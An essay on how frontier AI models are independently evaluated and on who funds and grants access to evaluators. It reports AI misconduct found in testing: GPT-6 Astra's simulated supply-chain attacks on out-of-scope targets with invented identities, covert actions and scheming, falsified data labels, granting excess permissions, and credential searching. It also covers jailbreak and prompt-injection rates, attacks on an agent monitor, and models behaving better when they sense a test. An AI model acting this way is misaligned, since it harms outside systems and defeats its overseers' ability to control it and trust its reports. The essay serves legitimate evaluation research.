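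UK AISI recreated this kind of situation in simulation before GPT-6 Astra's public release. It gave the model a difficult cybersecurity challenge on which earlier attempts had failed, and made it seem that internet access had been left on by accident. Other language models invented the response to every command, so nothing Astra did could affect a real system. The testers also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are separate programs that block harmful activity. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that this let them measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes.

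In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out complete supply-chain attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Astra wrote malicious code for outside software projects, invented identities to submit it under, and in some runs argued against accurate security reviews. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, but UK AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

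The comparison is limited because the first instructions didn't explicitly prohibit using the internet. UK AISI then reran the 10 scenarios most likely to trigger attacks, telling Astra more plainly that anything unlisted was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Much of the behaviour therefore came from a permissive reading of vague instructions, which is still a problem because people will often give agents vague instructions. The 4 remaining attacks are harder to excuse, but with only 49 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

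Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, but an automated reply is realistic for an agent left running overnight.

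Completing an attack also depends on skill as well as inclination. Astra is a better hacker than Sol, so part of the gap may come from attacks that Sol would have tried but could not finish. Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only when they really were, the test would be much weaker evidence about its behavior on real networks. UK AISI doesn't assume this, because models in earlier incidents had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then gone out of bounds.

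OpenAI's system card, published on 3 September, contains a lower figure from UK AISI's testing. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Since the published rates for the same kind of test are 12% and 29.2%, neither should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

The ranking of the models can also change from one test to another. On OpenAI's honeypot test, which also uses very hard hacking problems with an out-of-scope target nearby, Sol attacked that target more than half the time and Astra never did. On UK AISI's test, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be right. OpenAI's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks, and it may have affected behaviour towards a planted server beside the assignment but not towards the open internet. A reader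 who had seen only OpenAI's own tests would have concluded that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its assignment.

UK AISI built its scenarios from past incidents and thinks the method can be scaled up considerably. The method alone can't find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and the institute calls finding them an urgent and open technical question.

### Training a model not to act covertly

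When a test finds bad behaviour, the developer can try to train it away and run the test again. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this for scheming in 2025. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda.

Nobody can observe a secret agenda directly, so researchers from OpenAI and Apollo measured covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. According to dig.watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, they found such behaviour in several companies' models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They then trained o3 and o4-mini using deliberative alignment, which teaches a model a set of written principles and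 how to reason about them before it acts. In this case, the principles were against covert action.

In scenarios designed to provoke covert actions, the rate fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Both reductions were about thirtyfold, but neither eliminated the behavior.

*OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations* reports the researchers' warning that situational awareness, a model's grasp of its circumstances, can confound the results. If the trained models recognised more of the scenarios as tests and behaved well for that reason, the true reduction in covert behaviour would be smaller than measured. Covert behaviour is also an imperfect proxy for scheming, because a model may hide an error without having any long-term goal, and a model with such a goal might see no reason to act covertly in the test scenarios. The study is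 therefore good evidence that training can suppress a measurable behaviour, but much weaker evidence that training removes its cause.

Apollo had the same difficulty when it tested Astra before release. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm that false data would do, Astra did so in none of 20,000 runs. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

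### From a single test to an audit

An alignment audit covers the finished model, how the developer trained it, and how it behaves when the developer uses it internally. The training and internal use help auditors judge whether a good test result will carry over to new situations.

Training records can show whether a model was trained for a test. OpenAI built the Auto-review evaluation after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have learned that test. An auditor who sees only the finished model has to rely on the company's account of this. Records also show how a tendency developed. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its own chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, and it is still investigating why. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise what the model wrote in its reasoning. An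 auditor with the records could check that claim, which matters because such training might teach a model to make its reasoning look innocent.

To study internal use before it happened, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending. A language model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring system then rated each ending from 0 to 4, where 3 meant an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval.

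Astra received 34 flags at level 3, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Because the counts are small, a rough 95% interval for the reduction runs from 30% to 69%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. In one flagged case, an employee wanted an hourly helper to fix failing tests, and Astra, without asking, gave the helper much broader permissions than the job required. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

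This design improves on invented scenarios because its tasks are real. To check realism, OpenAI had another model pick the original from pairs of real and simulated endings. It chose the simulated ending 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

At such low rates, however, the monitor's mistakes become important. Astra's 34 flags amount to 0.063% of tasks. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 innocent endings (a made-up figure), about 27 of the 34 flags would be false. OpenAI reports that level 4, for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, has only come up as a false alarm or in artificial tests of the monitor. People can review the 34 flags by hand, but the roughly 54,000 unflagged endings are too many to search for cases the monitor missed.

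OpenAI says these results show that Astra is better aligned than Sol. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI has shown only that Astra scores higher on an evaluation. It accepts that Astra is much better on "mundane alignment", or whether one would feel comfortable using the model for practical work, but distinguishes this from the alignment that would matter in a far more capable system. The deployment simulation supports the point about mundane alignment because it samples everyday work, but it offers little evidence about what a model would do in a rare situation where misbehaviour would bring large gains.

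### Attacking the safeguards

In a safeguard evaluation, a human or automated attacker tries to get past the system's protections, which may have several layers. These include the model's trained refusals and often classifiers and account monitoring as well. Testing the model without the outer layers helps the developer find which layer is weak, while testing everything together comes closer to what a criminal would face. OpenAI's main jailbreak tests, which use inputs designed to get around a model's refusals, cover only the model.

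The result of a safeguard test depends on who the attacker is and what they know. A fixed list of old attacks is easy to run and allows comparison between models, but a developer may have trained against the same list. OpenAI therefore took half the prompts in its fixed tests from an automated attacker it had kept out of training. It also runs adaptive attackers, which read the model's answers and change their approach over many turns. If anyone can download the model, the tester has to assume an attacker who can retrain it. UK AISI found in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of downloadable protein models was an effective safeguard but might not survive further training.

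The attacker's budget can matter even more. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model counts as safe at a budget of n attempts only if it withstands all n. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the attacker's chance of getting through at least once is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks in a test of prompt injection, where malicious instructions sit in a web page or document that the agent reads, up from 96.23%. The formula gives a rough idea of what such rates would mean for a persistent attacker:

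| Attempts | Chance of a breach at 96.23% | Chance of a breach at 99.79% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 32% | 2% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 88% |

Repeated attacks aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and some targets may resist every attempt. Evaluators therefore do better to measure success over repeated attempts than to calculate it from the success rate of single attempts. The security company Gray Swan measured repeated attempts for Astra, using 1,810 selected attacks. It estimated that attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The safeguards had improved considerably, but an attacker who could try many scenarios would still get through.

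Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. A model may stop refusing and still give a useless answer, so OpenAI scores whether the answer could meaningfully help with the harmful request. UK AISI has measured how long skilled attackers need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. Between model generations, this time rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025. Every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. Several hours of expert work will deter a casual user but not a well-funded group, and if whoever finds a jailbreak publishes the method, others may be able to use it without any expertise.

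A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on these tests, so developers also measure how often their models turn down legitimate requests. This is difficult when the same question could come from a student or from someone planning a poisoning.

### Requests with both good and bad uses

DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions that are ambiguous because, for instance, a process for making a useful material might also serve to make a dangerous one. Earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale AI developed DualChem with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US government's AI testing centre. Experts chose DualChem's questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

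Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the set. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. Their judgements of how serious a question was differed significantly from the experts'. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered.

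Answering a dual-use question is sometimes right, because most people who ask about a chemical process have a legitimate reason, and a model that refused every such question would be of little use to chemists. The more troubling finding is that models didn't refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, as the researchers had expected them to. Developers can't fix this just by making models better at recognising dangerous questions, because the models already recognise many of them and answer anyway.

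The models' errors limit the immediate danger, since a novice who gets a wrong answer half the time may not know which answers are wrong. That protection will shrink as models get better at chemistry, unless they also get better at refusing. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for outside chemists to judge whether the experts rated the risks sensibly.

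## Who carries out independent evaluations, and who pays for them?

Scale AI, which built the DualChem questions with the US government, earns most of its money by preparing training data for AI developers. In 2025 one of those developers, Meta, bought 49% of Scale. If Scale declared a Meta model safe, most people would want to know about that stake before relying on the verdict, though the stake doesn't make the chemistry questions wrong.

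Nonprofits, commercial firms and government institutes all carry out independent tests of frontier models. They do similar work, often together, but they have different sources of funding and face different pressures.

### Nonprofits

METR measures what AI agents can do, reviews developers' own risk reports and investigates incidents. It is funded mainly by donations. In October 2024 it announced a grant of about $17 million (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). CNBC (2026) reports that METR received $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024, based on a tax filing, and has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced commitments of around $71 million raised in six months. Donors may spread a commitment over several years, so the $71 million isn't directly comparable with the 2024 total, but METR is clearly much better funded than it was. METR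 lists UK AISI among its donors and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, so public money already supports a private evaluator.

Transluce, a registered US charity that builds tools for analysing what agents do, will spend six weeks from December 2026 judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Redwood Research lent an employee to a three-week exercise with METR, in which they attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

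Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's research and policy work resemble a nonprofit's, but it also advertises a product, Watcher, on the web page of its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). If a developer that Apollo assesses bought Watcher, Apollo would have a reason to keep that developer happy.

### Commercial firms

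Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests models for hacking ability and raised $80 million from investors in 2025. Vals AI builds benchmarks of professional tasks. According to CNBC, it grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. According to The Information, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the offer down. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less information than an assessment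 written for outsiders would.

### Government institutes and their agreements with developers

UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, depend on politicians for funding rather than on donors or customers. The British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became UK AISI in 2023. Congress gave the US institute up to $10 million in 2024. The two sums cover different periods, so they can't be compared exactly, but the US started with by far the smaller testing budget even though it has nearly all the Western frontier developers.

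Founders Pledge, which directs charitable donations, argues that CAISI, UK AISI and the European AI Office must subcontract or rely on outside experts even to fulfil their basic mandates. Government tests may therefore draw on the same small pool of experts as private ones.

The institutes test models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed one with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, giving it access to major new models before and after their release. The US government extended these arrangements in 2026. The institute tests a developer's model and reports its findings, and the developer decides what to do. OpenAI says in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it gave outside assessors both early versions and the final launch candidates of o3, a 2025 model.

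The developer gets expert testing it doesn't pay for, and the government learns about a model before the public can use it. The weakness is that the developer still makes the final decision about release. Hashim writes in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that the public is at the mercy of a company "grading its own homework", and that no developer should decide alone whether its model is safe to release.

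The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary too. It encourages each company to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator of the company's choice. CNBC notes that President Trump seems unwilling to impede the industry's growth.

Governments can also have business with developers. In February 2025, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The agreement still counts as a conflict of interest, although it evidently hasn't stopped the institute from publishing awkward findings about leading models since then.

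### Accenture and METR as contrasting cases

In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to bring Anthropic's model Claude to large companies. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Nine months later Anthropic chose Accenture as an embedded evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, about 15 times what METR received in 2024.

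Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, so an evaluator who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. The joint business group creates a separate conflict of interest, which would remain even if Faculty worked for free, because Accenture makes money when companies adopt Claude and a report of a serious flaw would hurt its sales.

However, Accenture is so large that losing Anthropic as a client would barely affect it. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the deal isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers' models and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. Accenture also has a reason to look for flaws, because its clients will blame it if Claude fails them. That reason is strongest for faults an office would notice and much weaker for a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, which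 Accenture's ordinary clients may never encounter.

According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't take donations from frontier companies' employees. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was previously open to donations from individual employees, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

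METR accepts a lot of free tokens from developers, in effect credits for running their models. These cost a developer less than they are worth to METR, which would otherwise have to raise the money or run fewer tests. Donors can reduce this dependence by paying for computing. For example, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving gave the research group Epoch AI $600,000 for computing in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*.

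However, donors can't buy access to an unreleased model. Only the developer can grant it, so even an evaluator that refuses all payment needs to be invited back. SecureBio has Anthropic's lowest level of access, and Anthropic says it will consider expanding this after SecureBio finishes its current review, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). Even without a threat, SecureBio's staff can see that a harsh review might hurt their chances of getting more access.

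So far, dependence on goodwill hasn't prevented critical reports. METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and UK AISI published its findings on Astra's simulated attacks. These cases are encouraging, but the sample is biased because outsiders don't see which questions evaluators chose not to investigate.

Developers can also influence who carries out an evaluation. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. These are reasonable grounds, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much.

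Rules are harder to write for staff who move between evaluators and developers. Paul Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI, then founded ARC, whose team tested GPT-4, and later became head of AI safety at the US institute. His experience at OpenAI made him better at the later jobs. But evaluators may go easy on former colleagues, or on a company they hope to join. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, its programme for embedded assessors has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on "cool-off periods".

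Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. According to The Straits Times, METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That policy addresses the concern about payment, but it can't remove the personal ties that critics also object to.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

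The public letter of 18 September 2026 appeared on the same day as Anthropic's announcement about Accenture. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent, keep editorial control and disclose their conflicts. The three bars described earlier, on ownership, other significant business and pay that depends on findings, belong here.
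2. Each developer takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the developer's board.
4. Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether with lawsuits or otherwise, and evaluators can be confident of remaining funded.
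5. Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own senior staff who do comparable work.

The conditions don't prohibit a developer from paying its evaluator. Accenture appears to fail the first condition because of its other business with Anthropic, and would fail it even if somebody else paid for the evaluation. A fixed fee would be allowed, but it doesn't settle whether the contract will be renewed. The fourth condition applies to renewal, and one way to meet it would be a contract of several years that the developer can't cancel over a report it dislikes.

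Many of the letter's signatories work for evaluators, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and Vals AI. They signed in a personal capacity, but their employers would benefit from rules that kept out a rich competitor. The letter's conditions therefore deserve careful scrutiny, though they would also bind the signatories' own organisations, some of which already fail to meet them. Eight weeks after its chief executive signed the letter, Transluce accepted a pilot at OpenAI with access that it openly says is not comparable to an employee's. A small organisation can publish minimum conditions more easily than it can insist on them in a negotiation.

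### What happens when companies choose their auditors

Other industries have had these problems for much longer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that many of its proposals build on independent auditing elsewhere.

The clearest evidence on how choosing and paying auditors affects their reports comes from pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers randomly selected a group of factories, assigned their auditors, paid the auditors from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors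 in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, how they were paid and how their work was checked all at once, so its results don't show which change mattered most. Checking is also harder in AI. A second team can repeat a measurement at the same chimney, but two honest teams may get quite different rates of misbehaviour from one model because they wrote different scenarios. A regulator could still have a second evaluator repeat some of the first one's tests on the same model.

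The best-known scandal involving evaluators paid by the company they check comes from financial auditing. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Together the fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was far more important to the Houston office that did the work. Andersen's size is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the team on the contract makes the judgements and their jobs may depend on keeping it.

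DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between consulting fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. They suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a ruined reputation outweighed the temptation of the fees. If they are right, AI evaluators have less reason to stay independent than auditors do, because investors who relied on a bad audit can sue the auditor, and AI evaluation has no well-established equivalent.

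After Enron, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years, and created an oversight board funded by fees on listed companies. Companies still paid for their own audits, so the reform was much milder than the system in the Gujarat experiment and fairly close to what the Evaluator Forum asks for.

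### Who should pay?

Direct payment by developers is fast because they already have the money and no parliament has to vote for it. Anthropic defends its funding of Accenture on the grounds that the work is important and urgent, and says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should be financially independent of the company they evaluate, which is hard to reconcile with paying one of them directly for long.

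A levy would take money from all developers and have someone else choose the evaluators, roughly as in Gujarat, but it could leave the evaluation system dependent on a few large payers. Before the US savings bank Washington Mutual failed in 2008, its fees supplied more than a tenth of its supervisor's revenue, and a bank unhappy with that agency could switch to another regulator. With only a handful of frontier developers, each would pay an even larger share of an AI levy. This dependence matters much less if the law requires developers to pay and gives them no choice of evaluator.

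Philanthropy has paid for much of the field so far, and it lets evaluators choose their own questions. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million, more than all the contributions METR received in 2024. But donors can lose interest or have ties to the industry, and the evaluators they fund have to compete with very rich companies for staff. Barnes writes that METR's recruiting is limited partly by its fundraising, given what AI companies pay.

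State funding can be larger and doesn't require a developer's approval, but it depends on the government in power. Founders Pledge warns that state-funded institutions can be dismantled, and the US institute has had three names in about three years.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, proposes that governments license private evaluators. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could become dependent on the big companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping". Licensing would exclude incompetent firms, but it wouldn't stop a developer from picking the most lenient licensed evaluator, so it works best together with a levy or random assignment. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer seems to me the most valuable of the proposed changes, whoever pays.

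### Too few evaluators to be strict?

All of these rules depend on having enough evaluators to choose from. Six METR employees, more than a tenth of its staff, now work inside Anthropic. Similar teams at five developers would take up well over half of METR's staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that even six people can't audit a frontier developer, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Barring everyone who has worked for a developer would shrink the supply further and exclude many of the people who know how the largest models are trained.

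The shortage of evaluators justifies some conflicts of interest more than others. It is a good reason to accept evaluators who once worked at a developer, after a waiting period and with the connection disclosed. It doesn't justify making pay depend on findings, since banning that practice wouldn't drive any evaluators away. It also doesn't justify developers paying their evaluators directly in the long run, because a pooled fund could pay the same people at Faculty to do the same work. Setting up such a fund takes time, which justifies direct payment for perhaps a year or two.

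Accenture's other business is the hardest case because a strict rule would deprive Anthropic of help from Faculty's staff. A reasonable compromise is to use them alongside an evaluator without that tie, and have both examine some of the same questions. METR already works inside Anthropic. If Faculty consistently found less to worry about than METR did on the same model, that would be a reason to suspect that the commercial tie had influenced its findings, or at least to ask Faculty for an explanation.

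## How much access does an outside evaluator need?

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. An evaluator can show that a model can write a working cyberattack with only the public product and one success. Showing that it can't takes far more access, because the evaluator has to rule out that the model refused, held back or lacked the right tools. Checking a claim about the company, such as that it monitors all its agents, may require a lot of access to records and staff but none to the model. If Faculty and METR ever disagreed about one of Anthropic's models, it might be because they had seen different things.

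### From the public product to the company's files

An evaluator with an ordinary account can check whether the product gives dangerous help to a customer who asks for it. If the model refuses, the evaluator still doesn't know whether it could have helped. With access to a helpful-only version and the outer classifiers switched off, the evaluator can test what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. If that version also fails, its written reasoning can help show whether it lacked the knowledge or withheld it.

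Sometimes a model recognises a test without writing that it has, and finding this out means looking inside it. A model's weights are the numbers that training has fixed, and its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Even limited access to these computations makes rare behaviour easier to measure. A model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability, so the log probability of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens:

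log P(answer) = Σ log P(token | everything before it)

Suppose a model would give a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With the log probabilities, they can calculate the figure in a single pass. (This gives the probability of one exact wording, so the chance of getting the same advice in any wording is higher.)

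Training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) can show whether training created or strengthened a tendency. Apollo Research tested checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a late one did so 87% of the time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Apollo expects some tendencies to peak partway through training and no longer be visible in the final version, the one everybody tests. It argues that testing final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development.

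With access to company records and staff, an evaluator can check whether the developer does what it claims. For example, a developer might respond to each worrying chain of thought by training the model on nicer-looking ones. Each correction could be sensible, but Apollo warns that enough of them come close to training the model to make its reasoning look good. An evaluator would need the history of those decisions to notice. Employees can also point out what the records omit. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says they "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Without such access, outsiders depend on what developers disclose. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported that their research models had compromised other organisations' systems. Holz points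 out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside could have discovered or verified these events.

### Three access levels for testing dangerous capabilities

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it in practical terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to supply a practical definition. It treats access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately, because a developer may provide plenty of one and little of another.

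An evaluator's access to a model can be divided into three kinds. With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model text and reads its replies. Access to helpful-only versions or to the model's written reasoning also counts as black-box, since the evaluator still sees only text. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log probabilities, and lets the evaluator train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives the evaluator all the activations, as well as the gradients, which show how small changes to the model's internal numbers would change its output.

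The information covers the training data, the product's settings and tools, the developer's own evaluations and its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access to checkpoints and helpful-only versions, written reasoning, classifiers on or off | Further training on the evaluator's data, log probabilities, classifier responses | Full activations and gradients, the classifiers themselves |
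| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, safeguard design and performance, the developer's statements about its own tests | Tool settings, detailed methods behind the developer's tests | Breakdown of the datasets, full test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suited to | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

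They match the levels to three standards in the code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes), but accept that others may read the code differently.

Many evaluators have received less than AL1. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. In a week or two, testers can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. The researchers considered AL2 clearly feasible for developers.

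An evaluator can partly make up for shallow access with more time, or for limited time with deeper access. But questioning a model is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Even an evaluator with the full training data would have to try the right trigger.

### Four levels of assurance about a company

An access level describes what an evaluator gets to see, but readers of a report also need to know how much they can rely on its conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. They apply to audits of whole companies as well as their models. The cost estimates are very rough.

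| Level | Time and estimated cost | Main access | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, safety cases, samples of logs, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
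| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods unknown even to expert designers |

After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report no evidence that a model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might report that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor might rule out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 may eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

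The levels extend to the whole company because an auditor who assesses a model correctly can still misjudge the risk. The audited product may be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions isn't. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent, and anyone who steals the weights can bypass all the product's safeguards.

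Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

Normal practice in December 2025 fell far short of this. Most evaluators worked under confidential contracts, had the same access as any customer, and published few details of their methods. They examined models much more often than they examined the companies themselves, and seldom repeated an evaluation after an update. Participation was voluntary and came mostly from a few developers. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms and reports, auditors who choose their own methods, and findings that expire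 automatically when a system changes in ways that undermine them. They would vary the timing by subject, with yearly or half-yearly reviews of governance, extra reviews after a release or an incident, and automated monitoring of settings that change daily.

Access at the leading developers has since improved. METR has employee-level access at Anthropic, and OpenAI offers its four assessors some of its checkpoints, source code and training data depending on their tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

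### What can evaluators learn from a model's internals?

White-box access is the most sensitive kind and the least tried. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests for loss of control need it because a deceptive model that can recognise a test could behave well until its release. Evaluators mostly look for this ability, called evaluation awareness, in the model's written reasoning, so they miss it when the model doesn't write it down.

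Apollo cites an experiment with OpenAI's o3 as evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. When researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Editing the reasoning takes more than ordinary black-box access. Anthropic went further and suppressed the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

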